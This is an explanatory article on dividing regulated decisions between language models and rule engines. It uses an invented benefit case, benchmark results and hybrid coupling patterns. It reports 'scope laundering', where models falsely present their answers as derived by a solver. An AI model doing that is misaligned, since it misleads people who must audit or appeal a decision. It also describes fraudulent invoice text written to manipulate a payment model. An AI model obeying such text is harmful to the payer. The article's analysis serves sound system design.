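# Dividing authority between language models and rule engines in regulated decisions

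## What is being divided when a model and a rule engine share a decision?

A regulated decision is a decision that an authority, hospital or company must make under rules that others can hold it to. Examples include how much tax a person owes, whether a family receives a benefit, which treatment a guideline recommends and whether an insurer pays a claim. Programs have long applied such rules. In Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Merigoux, a computer scientist, describes a class of programs that businesses and administrations use to handle pay and tax. More recently, organisations have begun to add software that can also read the letters and payslips the calculations depend on.

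The newer software, the language model, is trained on text and produces text, including structured data such as a filled-in form. It may answer the same question differently on different runs, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) traces mostly to random draws inside the model. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer every time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put each of 500 questions to three leading models twenty times at temperature zero, and answers still changed between runs. Those models are now old. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that some reasoning models ignore the setting altogether, and that two runs of DeepSeek's R1 on one prompt reached the same correct answer by different derivations.

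A rule engine is software that applies explicit rules to structured facts, meaning values in named fields, such as "monthly income: 2,360". It gives the same output for the same input and can show which rules it used, but if a rule is wrong, the engine will repeat the mistake in every case the rule affects.

The binding decision is the output that changes a person's legal or practical position unless someone overturns it. An engine's result need not be that output. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a British immigration pilot in which an engine evaluates eligibility, but solicitors review the evaluation and still make the decision. A benefits agency could run the same engine and send its result straight to the applicant as its decision.

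### A household applies for a benefit

Under an invented benefit scheme, a household of three qualifies if its monthly income is at most 2,400, and a household of two if it is at most 2,000. The benefit is 900 minus 30% of income. Two parents apply with their student son. Their only income is one wage. The payslip shows 1,180, which the employer pays twice a month, so their monthly income is 2,360. The son counts as a household member only if he is "temporarily absent".

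If he is temporarily absent, the household has three members and its income is under the limit of 2,400. Thirty per cent of 2,360 is 708, and the correct benefit is 192 a month. If he is not temporarily absent, the household has two members, its income is over 2,000, and it gets nothing.

Before the family receives a letter, someone or something has to carry out five steps.

| Step | In the household case | Kind of work |
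|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | Obtain the payslip and papers about the son | Clerical, with some judgement about when the file is complete |
| Extract facts | 1,180 per payment, two payments a month, a son who studies | Reading |
| Classify the facts | Decide whether the son is "temporarily absent" | Judgement |
| Apply the rules | 2 × 1,180 = 2,360; 2,360 ≤ 2,400; 900 − 708 = 192 | Calculation |
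| Explain the result | Write a letter that gives the amount and the reasons | Restating the derivation in plain words |

Extraction and classification are separate tasks, though they are easy to confuse because a caseworker often does both in one glance at a document. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) had a language model extract the facts from criminal-court opinions and leave out the courts' legal evaluations. German lawyers call fitting facts to legal terms "subsumption", and *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, scores this step separately. It gives 25 of 100 points for subsumption and 40 for the correctness of the result, so an answer can reach the right result and still lose points for how it applied the legal terms to the facts.

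### Authority at each step

Having authority over a step means producing the output that the next step takes as given. A designer can assign authority differently at each step. The handoff is the point where authority passes from the model to the engine, or from either to a person.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compares three arrangements for calculating tax, using nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code and a hundred invented taxpayers. In the first, the model receives the statutes and facts as plain text and calculates the tax itself. In the second, the model translates both into a program, which a logic engine then runs. In the third, people have already translated the statutes, and the model translates only the facts of the case. The engine does the arithmetic in the second and third arrangements,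 but of these two, the model has authority over what the statute means only in the second.

The applicant may also have to do the classifying. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* that an online form with fixed options leaves citizens to work out which option describes them. Their prototype, built on a Danish Covid-19 guideline, moves that work to a language component. When a citizen who is asked about living with the infected person types "No way, it is my neighbor", the component records a "No". The rule engine, which keeps the official state of the case, then determines what follows. The citizen can see the recorded answer and correct it.

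Even collecting documents can affect the outcome, because whoever decides that the file is complete partly decides the case. Chalkidis and colleagues also encoded part of the Danish guideline on study grants for students with disabilities. Under that guideline, the agency may ask a student for more information and must set a deadline. If the student neither replies nor asks for an extension, the agency decides with the information it has, and often rejects the application.

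The explanation comes last, and a model can word it without choosing the outcome. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to couple a model with rules. In one, the rules derive "admitted" or "not admitted" and the model phrases the reply. The program accepts the reply only if it contains the decision word that the rules supplied.

### How a rule engine reaches a result

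In the classic demonstration, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated much of a 1981 statute on citizenship into Prolog, a programming language built on logic. Every rule in the program has one conclusion and the conditions that together suffice for it, in the form "A if B and C". A fact is a rule with no conditions, such as "Peter was born in the U.K."

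The engine works backwards. Asked whether Peter is a British citizen, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and turns the conditions into new questions. Was he born in the United Kingdom? Was that after the Act came into force? Was a parent a citizen, or settled in the country, at the time? Some of these it answers from other rules and some from stored data, and the rest it puts to the user. A user who typed "why" in reply to a question saw the chain of rules that had made it relevant. A user who typed "how" after the answer saw the rule and the established conditions behind it. That record is the trace, and the path from facts to conclusion that it documents is the derivation. (Other engines run forwards, from the facts to whatever follows from them.)

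The household's benefit fits the same form:

```
benefit is 900 − 0.30 × income    if household qualifies
household qualifies               if size is 3 and income ≤ 2,400
household qualifies               if size is 2 and income ≤ 2,000
size is 3                         if son is temporarily absent
size is 2                         if son is not temporarily absent
income is payment × payments per month
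```

The engine starts from the benefit, which requires that the household qualifies. The rule for three members requires the son to be temporarily absent, and no rule defines that, so the answer has to come from outside the engine. If the answer is "yes", the household size is 3. The income rule multiplies 1,180 by 2, the result passes the test against 2,400, and the benefit rule returns 192. An auditor can follow each line of the trace back to a rule, but the trace doesn't show whether the "yes" was justified or whether anyone misread the payslip.

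### When the answer is "unknown"

Suppose nobody has established whether the son is temporarily absent. Prolog usually treats whatever it fails to prove as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. This suits exceptions well, since it is natural to proceed as though no exception applies to a person if no one can show that one does. In the household case the effect is harsh, because missing information leads to a refusal. The engine fails to prove that the son is temporarily absent, concludes that he is not, sets the size at 2, finds that 2,360 is above 2,000 and refuses, and the trace looks as orderly as before.

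Sergot and colleagues ran into this problem. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. When both parents are unknown, a program that treats "cannot show that a parent qualifies" as "no parent qualifies" denies the infant citizenship, the opposite of what Parliament intended. They changed the rule so that the program checks the parents' status only once both parents have been identified.

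A more general remedy is to allow a third result besides true and false. In FrameX, the rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use, a program can declare that a missing fact is unknown. "Not" is then true only where the program's author has declared the information complete. Handschuh and colleagues also distinguish a logical unknown from a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format and a judgement of "unclear". The distinction matters because an unknown may call for another document from the family, while a failed call may only need a second attempt.

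In three-valued logic, "unknown and false" is false, because one false condition is enough to make the rule fail. "Unknown and true" is unknown. If the household earned 2,600, it would fail both income limits, and the engine could refuse without an answer about the son. At 1,900 it would pass both and receive 330 either way. An engine that merely combines values would still return unknown at 1,900, because each rule contains an unsettled condition. It has to try both possibilities to find that they give the same result. At 2,360 the results differ, and logic alone can't determine which one applies. The engine can at most return a qualified answer, in this case 192 if the son is temporarily absent. The nationality program did the same when it reported that Peter was a citizen "if he is of good character".

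### From the nationality program to languages for law

The idea of writing law in logical form is older than the 1986 nationality program. Sergot and colleagues credit Layman Allen with arguing in 1957 that it would help people draft clearer rules. By 1977 a system called TAXMAN was reasoning over tax law, as Simpson and colleagues recount. The nationality program showed that a substantial statute could also be written in logical form. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months of 1983 without expert legal help. Part of the result, about 150 rules, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The program was an experiment that the team never meant to turn into a working service.

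The rule engine's nearest relatives were expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules of thumb. Their builders had to learn those rules from the specialist, which was slow. Builders working from legislation avoid most of that work because the rules are already written down. Conventional programmers could use decision tables, which match combinations of conditions to outcomes, or decision trees, in which each complete branch represents one rule. Both are simple to build in ordinary programming languages, but they only work for the kinds of questions their designer had in mind.

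Statutes are awkward to program because they state the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, use the US tax rule on selling one's home as an example. One paragraph excludes the gain from income, the next caps the exclusion at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another cancels the exclusion for anyone who used it in the previous two years. Code in most programming languages puts the special cases first. Catala, the language they designed for law, lets a programmer keep the statute's order and mark each exception as overriding the general rule, so that a lawyer can check code and text side by side. While encoding French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. Inria's *package catala* still describes the language as a research project.

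Governments have taken up the broader idea under the name "Rules as Code", with programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany since 2020. Simpson and colleagues have returned to the same nationality statute, using a language model to draft the rules and an engine to execute them.

### Calculation and judgement

Merigoux and colleagues confine their language to what they call computational law (tax, family benefits, pensions), where the categories are well defined and nobody expects judgement. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar line, treating tax and financial regulation as tractable and constitutional interpretation as not. This distinction is a fair guide to where encoding is useful, but it is too coarse for dividing up a single case. The household's benefit would count as computational law on any such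 list, yet one of its conditions, "temporarily absent", still calls for judgement.

Lawyers call a term like that open-textured, meaning that applying it takes judgement. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, define an open-textured concept as one whose conditions are not tightly stated, so courts settle them case by case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the expression in 1945, as Zeifert recounts in *Rethinking Hart*. H. L. A. Hart brought it into legal theory, describing a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A son in a hall of residence who comes home every weekend is probably in the core of "temporarily absent". One who has signed a two-year lease and taken a job in the other city is in the penumbra, or perhaps outside the term altogether.

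Some theorists doubt that even a rule's core cases can be settled without considering its purpose. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, and Lon Fuller replied with a working truck set up there as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for. Calculating "monthly income" can raise the same question when a payslip includes a refund of travel expenses, because someone must decide whether the refund counts as income before doing the arithmetic.

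Drafters often use vague words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" deliberately, to leave room for circumstances they could not list. A programmer who replaces these words with a fixed test changes the law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that software could still verify whether an analysis of an open-textured term has addressed every required factor, even where it cannot verify the conclusion.

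When a rule contains an open-textured term, a rule engine usually takes as input the answer to whether the term applies. Bench-Capon and Visser observe that the nationality program's method treats "aged over 65" and "showed good cause for a late claim" alike, as conditions to which a user answers yes or no. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, an assessment by a research project on law and computation, adds that only courts and tribunals can settle such meanings with authority, so a result based on a user's reading may not match theirs. The household's file records "temporarily absent: yes" and "payments per month: 2" in the same format, and the engine gives both the same weight.

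## Can a language model apply the rules by itself?

In the household's case, the engine makes a few comparisons and does some arithmetic. A current language model can do both, which is the first argument for leaving out the engine. Engines also take work, since someone has to encode the scheme, revise the code whenever the law changes, and guess in advance which facts will matter. An engine with no field for refunded travel expenses will never take them into account, while a model that reads the payslip and the statute together can. The model also doesn't need the documents converted into fields first, which loses details. And since two caseworkers may well decide the same file differently, it seems unfair to reject a model merely because its answers vary.

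The strength of this argument depends largely on how accurately models apply rules, and their accuracy has improved fast. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models of the time correctly calculated fewer than a third of the US federal tax returns in a simplified set that included all the necessary information. The models misused tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged eligibility.

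### Taxes and benefits from memory

PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), a benchmark of 46 models, provides more recent figures. Each model receives descriptions of 100 US households and estimates 18 outputs, including federal and state income tax, tax credits, benefits and yes-or-no questions about health coverage. PolicyEngine samples the households from an enhanced version of the Current Population Survey and applies the rules for 2026. The models get no tools, so they can't look up thresholds or run calculations and must rely on their training. The prompt states the facts about each household, so the models don't have to extract them from documents such as payslips. The benchmark therefore comes close to testing only how well models apply the rules.

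In the snapshot of 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led with 95.0% of outputs exactly right, at 2.7 cents per household. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 93.7%. GPT-6 Luna still reached 92.1% at 0.2 cents per household. That is probably good enough for a family that wants a rough idea of what to expect before applying.

The reference answers come from PolicyEngine's own simulation software, described in *policyengine* (Ahmadi and Volk, 2026) as a tool for analysing tax and benefit policy. PolicyEngine warns that these answers are "not administrative truth". A score of 95% therefore measures agreement with a rule engine. If the engine contains an encoding error, meaning a rule that differs from the law, a model that gets the law right loses the point. The benchmark can't show a model outperforming the engine or the value of combining the two. *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) describes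 an early version of the benchmark that also let models call PolicyEngine's software, but a model that calls the software correctly and copies the result gets full marks by construction.

A 5% error rate per output can affect more than 5% of households when each household has several outputs. Suppose that each of the 100 households has 18 outputs and that 5% of the 1,800 outputs are wrong. There would be 90 errors, or nearly one per household on average. The number of households affected would depend on how the errors cluster.

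| How the 90 errors fall | Households with at least one error | Households with none |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 outputs wrong in the same few households | 5 | 95 |
| Independently of each other | about 60 | about 40 |
| Never more than one per household | 90 | 10 |

The middle row is 0.95 raised to the 18th power, which is about 0.40. For a household with only five outputs that matter, the same calculation gives 0.77. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but there is little reason to assume this. Outputs share facts and intermediate results, so a model that miscounts the members of a household may get several benefits wrong at once, and an error in taxable income can make both the federal and the state tax wrong. Some outputs are also much easier than others. A well-paid couple is entitled to nothing under most benefit schemes, and these zeros are easy to get right. If easy zeros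 make up much of the score, the error rate for people who depend on benefits could be well above 5%.

Errors can also cluster across households. A model that gets an income limit wrong will tend to give wrong answers for everyone near that limit. An engine with a wrong limit would do much the same, but a programmer can find the number in the engine and correct it. The exact-match score also doesn't show how much money is at stake, and PolicyEngine computes a separate score for that.

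Models working alone might do better than 95%, since an agency would presumably give them the current rules and a calculator. Tools seem to matter a good deal for questions about SNAP, the US food benefit. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests models on 459 question scenarios, concluded that a model's use of its tools mattered more than its prior knowledge because the rules shift constantly. The best model as of June 2026, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of questions correctly. The benchmark measures guidance to the public, where a good answer needs more than a correct benefit amount.

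Scores drop much further when the facts are messy. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark built by Surge AI, gives agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which instructions are incomplete and records conflict. Surge AI reports that the best agent passed 10.8% of attempts, where a pass requires 95% of the marks. The low pass rate is not evidence that a rule engine would do better. In one example, a client named Anna asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly finds that either date preserves the tax exclusion for selling one's home, but it doesn't mention that she will stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed. An engine given the two dates would have returned the same correct answers, also without the warning.

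### Longer protocols and longer lists

PolicyBench compares models' answers with a rule engine's. Handschuh and colleagues, at the University of St. Gallen, tested models alone and systems combining models with rules on the same cases. For their main comparison, they wrote intake protocols, which are lists of questions like those a nurse or clerk works through with a caller. Each had between 4 and 96 questions. In one arrangement, a model had all the rules in its prompt, held the conversation and decided the case. In the other, rules chose each question, a model phrased it, another model call judged whether the reply answered it, and rules decided what followed.

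In conversations of up to 48 questions, the model alone did about as well as the combined system. It decided at least 58 of 60 conversations correctly at each length, and the combined system decided all 60. The model's score fell to 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Handschuh and colleagues class 45 of these 50 errors as unsafe. The combined system decided correctly in all 770 of its runs.

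With only 60 runs, a model that gets 58 right could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 89% and 99%, so "about as well" may hide a difference that an agency with a million cases would notice. The collapse at 64 questions is far too large to be chance. It is unclear how far that result generalizes, because the protocols are synthetic, most of the measurements use one model family, and the team built the rule engine it was testing. A stronger model would probably reach its limit later. The number 64 also refers to rules that the model must apply within one conversation. A tax code contains thousands of rules, but a wage earner's return may use only a few dozen of them.

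Handschuh and colleagues themselves list the situations in which a model alone did as well or better, and advise starting with the question of whether a combined system is needed at all:

- With few rules, as in the conversations of up to 48 questions, the engine brought no measurable gain in accuracy.
- In a clean review of five documents, a strong model alone was right in 12 of 12 runs, at 0.28 cents instead of 0.72 and in a third of the time.
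- On cost, the combined system had no advantage in conversations once they counted the provider's discount for text that the model had already processed.
- With a small open model of 8 billion parameters, the combined system extracted facts worse than the model alone (45% against 60%). Its rules accepted a fact only with a verbatim quotation from the document, and the small model was so bad at quoting that they threw out correct values.

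The engine helped most where an answer had to cover many objects. Given a portfolio of 100 agreements in 376 documents, a model at a low effort setting answered questions about single agreements correctly but failed in all six attempts to produce a complete and exact list. When the model only extracted the facts and the engine compiled the lists, all ten answers were right. The extraction had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. If later answers from the engine cost almost nothing, the extraction pays for itself after about 36 questions.

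A weak model also gained more from the engine than a strong one. The model decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly alone and 30 of 30 with the engine when its reasoning mode, which lets it work through intermediate steps before answering, was off. Handschuh and colleagues ran six models of up to 70 billion parameters on their own machines. None met the standard alone, but one with 9 billion parameters was good enough for single decisions in the combined system. This might matter to a hospital that is not allowed to send patient data to an outside provider.

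In one further comparison, on simulated calls to a telephone triage line, the model alone did better at first. It was right in 274 of 280 runs, and the combined system in only 243. The engine's record of verdicts made it easy to trace the combined system's errors to a single fault in the component that judged callers' replies. After a correction in one place, the combined system was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with callers it had not met before. This made it about as accurate as the model alone, so the engine brought no gain in accuracy here.

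### Right answers without a derivation

A model that imitates a logic engine well enough might also be able to supply the engine's reasoning along with the answer. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested this on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a clause, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They relabelled the examples by strict logic, under which a statement follows only if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false. For example, "Recipient shall use the information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed" does not entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose.

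Five models handled the examples in several ways, three of which matter most here. In the first, plain classification, a model read the text and answered. In the second, a model translated the clause and the statement into formal logic, then worked out what a solver would conclude. In the third, a model also translated them, but a solver called Z3, which checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, ran the translation. The percentages are shares of correct answers.

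| Model | Plain classification | Model reasons over the logic | Solver runs the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

All five models scored higher when they reasoned over the logic themselves than when the solver did it. Two of them scored highest with plain classification. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%, and two of the solver results were lower than that.

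The solver did worse even on labels that ought to have suited an engine, but its accuracy depended on translations written by the models. One translation of a contract clause about returning materials on request added permissions and surviving obligations that appear nowhere in the clause. Much of the code also failed to run. Even after three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's remained invalid, though none of Claude's did. The result is therefore evidence against letting a model write new logic for every case. It is much weaker evidence against an engine whose rules people wrote and tested beforehand, as in Jurayj and colleagues' setup, where the models translated only the facts.

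However, models often presented a definite answer as the solver's when actually running the same logic returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid inputs. Many of these answers may have been right, given the models' higher scores, but the supposed derivation did not lead to them. This matters because a person who appeals against a refusal has to challenge the derivation.

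The methods also differ in the kinds of errors they make. With plain classification, Claude said that a statement followed when the label was "neutral" in 20.3% of all examples. Reasoning over the logic cut this to 8.9%, and the solver cut it to 3.9%. An office that would rather request another document than assume a fact might choose the solver despite its lower overall score. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could also find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, and a lawyer could accept or reject them. The result would be a qualified answer, like "192 if the son is temporarily absent".

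None of the five models is among today's strongest, and the human annotators disagreed with each other on 19% of the labels, mostly over whether a clause gave enough support for a statement. The exact percentages will change. But the study establishes that a model can give a correct answer and a false account of how it reached that answer, and an accuracy score cannot detect this.

### What an engine adds at any accuracy

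Even if a model made no more mistakes than a rule engine, the engine would still have three properties that a regulated decision may need.

A rule engine gives repeatable results, and an operator can make a model's results partly repeatable by storing its answers. The St. Gallen systems store every answer with its date, model and inputs, and retrieve it when an identical request arrives instead of calling the model again. This lets an auditor replay a case, but it doesn't ensure the same answer for someone in the same circumstances whose letter is worded differently, because the system treats that letter as a new request. Caseworkers are inconsistent too, so comparing the model with them is fair up to a point, but nobody regards their inconsistency as a merit, and appeals exist partly to correct it.

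A rule engine's trace records the steps that produced its result. Changing a stated reason and rerunning the engine tests this, because the outcome should change too. If the trace shows that the household qualified because the son was temporarily absent, setting that fact to "no" produces a refusal. A language model's explanation is further text from the same model, and it may cite the son's absence when something else in the file determined the answer. Editing the file and rerunning the model is a similar test, but the answer may also change for reasons unrelated to the edit, so a single run proves little.

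An agency can test a change to a rule engine by rerunning old files. Suppose the invented scheme raises the income limit for two people from 2,000 to 2,100. The agency changes one number and runs last year's files again. Only two-person households with an income above 2,000 and up to 2,100 should get a different result, and any other difference points to a mistake. When the policy exists only as sentences in a prompt, the agency can still run the same files through the model before and after editing the sentence, so Handschuh and colleagues go too far in holding that nothing can test such a policy. But the agency would have to run each file several times to separate the effect of the edit from the model's ordinary variation, and good results on those files would be weaker evidence about the next one than they would be with a rule engine.

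A model's results can also change while the law stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, and the newer model scored lower on PolicyBench, at 90.6% compared with 95.0%. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% under the benchmark's standard call, which switched off its extended reasoning, and 90.0% when PolicyEngine reran it with a different setting. An agency could alter thousands of entitlements just by upgrading its model or changing a technical option.

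### A model that writes its own program

Today's models write and run code, which weakens the contrast between a model and an engine. A model asked for the household's benefit could write a ten-line program, run it and report 192. The arithmetic would then be as reliable as any engine's, and the run would leave a genuine trace. Scope laundering becomes avoidable too, as long as the surrounding software takes the figure directly from the run, not from the model's report.

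The program's other benefits depend on when the model writes it. If the model writes a new program for each case, the trace accurately records what the program did, but not why the model included one exception and left out another. Two identical households may get slightly different programs, and so different versions of the law. When the limit changes, there is no fixed program to test. Wang and colleagues' solver pipeline used a new translation for each case.

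If the model writes the program once, and the agency reviews it, keeps it and runs every case through it, all three properties return. The model could also start from rules that someone has already encoded, such as the US tax forms that emmilco publishes as executable data in *us-tax-model*. But the agency would then have a rule engine written by a model, and it would still need someone to check that the program matches the law. The program would also still need an input stating whether the son is "temporarily absent".

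## How can a language model and a rule engine be coupled?

A person or a program has to give the engine a "yes" or "no" about the son, and an agency can arrange this in several ways. The arrangement determines whether a check catches the model's mistake or the mistake reaches a caseworker or the family's letter. Handschuh and colleagues describe thirteen patterns. Eleven come from applications of FrameX, their own rule engine, and the other two appeared repeatedly in entries to a hackathon in October 2026. Six of the patterns are enough to take the household's case from payslip to letter. Most of the others serve different purposes, such as drafting rules or remembering earlier conversations.

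### Requests and receipts

All the patterns use the same exchange. When a rule needs outside information, such as a reading of the payslip, the engine issues a request. A separate program, the host, sends the request to the model and writes the reply back as a receipt, which is a set of dated facts about that request. Another rule then accepts the reported value as a fact, rejects it with a reason or leaves the matter unknown, so the model never writes directly into the facts the engine calculates from. A request can also go to a person, whose answer comes back as a receipt too.

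Handschuh and colleagues hold every coupling to five invariants, conditions that must stay true however a designer combines the patterns:

1. Text from a model is data. The engine never runs rules that a model wrote until a check has admitted them.
2. The system stores every answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs.
3. Rules decide whether a statement counts, which step comes next and when the task is complete.
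4. A statement counts because of evidence that rules can check, such as a quotation that occurs in the document, and never because the model reports high confidence.
5. A failed call, a badly formatted reply, an "unclear" judgement and a logical unknown remain four different results.

The third invariant is weaker than it sounds. A rule may formally accept "temporarily absent: yes", but if only the model's reading supports the "yes", that reading in effect determines whether the family gets 192 or nothing.

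### The model extracts facts

In Model as Sensor, the model extracts facts from documents and the rules accept or reject each one. For a payslip, the model returns one row per statement, with a field name, a value and a verbatim quotation. The host then searches the document for the quotation. A rule accepts the value only if the quotation is found and this kind of document can establish this kind of fact. A payslip can establish a payment of 1,180 but not that a son is temporarily absent, so the rule would reject a row recording the absence even if its quotation appeared in the payslip.

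The engine calculates the binding result from the accepted facts. The model can't award a benefit, but it can cause a wrong award. Suppose it wrongly reports 1,180 as the monthly income and quotes the payslip line that shows this amount. The value is accepted because the quotation is genuine and payslips state income. The engine then subtracts 354 from 900 and awards 546 instead of 192. At that income the family would qualify with either two or three members, so nobody would have to settle whether the son counts as a member.

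Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern does not catch a plausible wrong value, and recommend a second reader, a person or a cross-check. If two models read the payslip and disagree, a rule can mark the value "unclear" and pass it on. But if both models overlook the second payment, they will agree and the rule will not catch the error.

### Rules choose the questions

Families also supply facts in conversation. The combined system in the intake-protocol tests uses the Rules Steer the Model design, in which a flow of rules chooses each question and the model only words it. A second model call judges whether the reply answers the question. It returns "answered", "not answered" or "unclear" rather than yes or no, because "no" could also mean that the applicant's answer was no. In a recorded run about university admission, the system asked which master's programme the applicant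 meant. The applicant replied "the Master", the second call returned "not answered", and the system asked again. After a set number of attempts, three by default, the flow takes another route, for example to an admissions officer.

The engine determines the result, and the model can neither skip a question nor end the interview early. This probably explains why the combined system stayed accurate even in the longest protocols. The weak point is the judge. If the parents say that their son "is away at the moment" and the judge counts this as confirming a temporary absence, the result may be wrong even though every later step is correct.

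CHAI (Conversational Hybrid AI), a Danish prototype by Chalkidis and colleagues, works in the same direction. Its process engine runs a graph of activities and the constraints between them. After every answer, the engine recalculates which activities are possible ("enabled"), which must still happen ("pending") and which no longer apply ("excluded"). A program between the engine and the language component selects the first question that is both enabled and pending, or, if there is none, the first enabled one, which may unlock others. The conversation ends when nothing is pending, and the engine returns its conclusion.

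The citizen can click an option or type freely. If they type, the language component receives the text with all open questions and their permitted values, so one message can answer several questions. In the household's case, a parent might write "I get 1,180 twice a month and our son is studying in another city". The component would answer the current question and suggest answers to others, and the parent would have to confirm each suggestion before the engine received it. If the parent later changed an earlier answer, the program would discard the unconfirmed suggestions, because they might have depended on it.

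The program also checks that each value has the right type, so a date must be a date and a choice must be on the list. If the component finds no answer, the program requests clarification a limited number of times, then moves on to the next pending question. These steps don't detect an answer that has the right type but the wrong meaning. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that the engine will never skip an obligation or reach a forbidden conclusion, but it may reach a permitted conclusion from a wrong answer. They also note that the component returns no confidence score that could flag doubtful readings. Under the fourth invariant, such a score would not justify accepting a reading.

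The main protection is therefore that citizens can see how the system understood them and edit the answer, which only helps if they understand the question. A parent who takes "temporarily absent" to mean "away this week" will confirm the wrong answer. Chalkidis and colleagues have a running prototype for the 11-page Covid-19 guideline but have not yet evaluated it. They plan to test it on synthetic cases that caseworkers have reviewed. Danish authorities already use the process engine in case-management systems, but its graphs become hard to follow beyond 20 to 30 activities, which could be a serious limit for a whole benefit scheme.

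### The model proposes an outcome

In Model Proposes, Rules Dispose, the model suggests an answer or an action, and rules accept it, reject it with a reason, or narrow the options. This adds little when calculating the household's benefit, because an engine that can check whether 192 is right can also calculate the amount itself. The design is more useful where rules can specify what must not happen but not what would be best. For example, a model handling the family's file might propose requesting another payslip, asking about the son, or sending a refusal. A rule could block the refusal while the son's status is unknown.

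In the catalogue's example, a model has up to four steps to tell an applicant which documents a degree requires. It may look up the requirements and finish. If it proposes sending an admission offer, a rule blocks it, and the next request to the model includes the reason. Finishing is also only a proposal, and the system counts the task as complete only if it has recorded a look-up.

Neither the model nor the rule engine can cause a binding result alone, because the model has to propose it and a rule has to permit it. But the rules can't check whether a permitted step is sensible. For example, the model could delay a family's case by requesting a third and a fourth payslip while nobody asks about the son, and still stay within its permissions. Handschuh and colleagues report one demonstration run of this pattern but no measurement of its benefit.

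### Rules pass on what they leave open

Division by Competence relies on the engine's third result, "unknown". The engine makes the binding decision in every case it can settle. A caseworker decides the rest, including files like the household's, where the result depends on the son. A model may read the file first and attach a note, such as "probably temporarily absent, comes home at weekends". The note has no formal authority, but a caseworker with forty files to close may adopt it without rereading the papers, in which case the model has in effect made the decision.

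Handschuh and colleagues rule out using the model's own confidence to decide that a file can skip human review. Their alternative fails when the engine gives a definite answer but should not. Suppose the payslip includes refunded travel expenses and the engine has no field for them. The engine finds every condition satisfied, so the file never reaches the caseworker. This is a scope error, in which the engine applies its rules to a case they were not written for. An engine can report a missing fact only if one of its rules refers to that fact.

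The pattern can also extend the engine over time. If the model keeps giving the same assessment for one kind of file, someone can turn that assessment into a draft rule and check it. No one has measured this pattern or the previous one yet. Handschuh and colleagues suggest reporting the share of cases handed on, the accuracy on cases the rules decided, and the cost of each.

### The stricter verdict wins

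In Fail-Safe Union, the rules and the model each give a verdict on the same case, and the stricter one takes effect. The catalogue's example is a payment desk that can release, hold or block a payment, in increasing order of strictness. The rules check limits and blocked accounts. The model reads the payment's stated purpose, where a fraudster might write that the chief executive has approved the transfer and that nobody should call back. Neither the rules nor the model can release a payment that the other has stopped. The system records which of them set the outcome.

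One hackathon team tested this on an agent that pays invoices, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus v1.5, an open model. The main test set had 500 synthetic invoices: 300 the agent had to reject and 200 it had to pay. The team also ran another set blind, before adding some of its later checks.

| | Model alone | Code checks alone | Stricter verdict wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad invoices paid, main set (of 300) | 178 | 89 | 0 |
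| Bad invoices paid, blind set (of 600) | 337 | 174 | 29 |
| Legitimate invoices held, main set (of 200) | 2 | not given | 7 |

On the blind set, nearly 5% of the bad invoices got through. That rate is probably a better guide to practice than the zero, because real fraudsters also send invoices that nobody anticipated when writing the checks. Even zero of 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Handschuh and colleagues took all these figures from result files in the team's code repository and did not rerun the tests.

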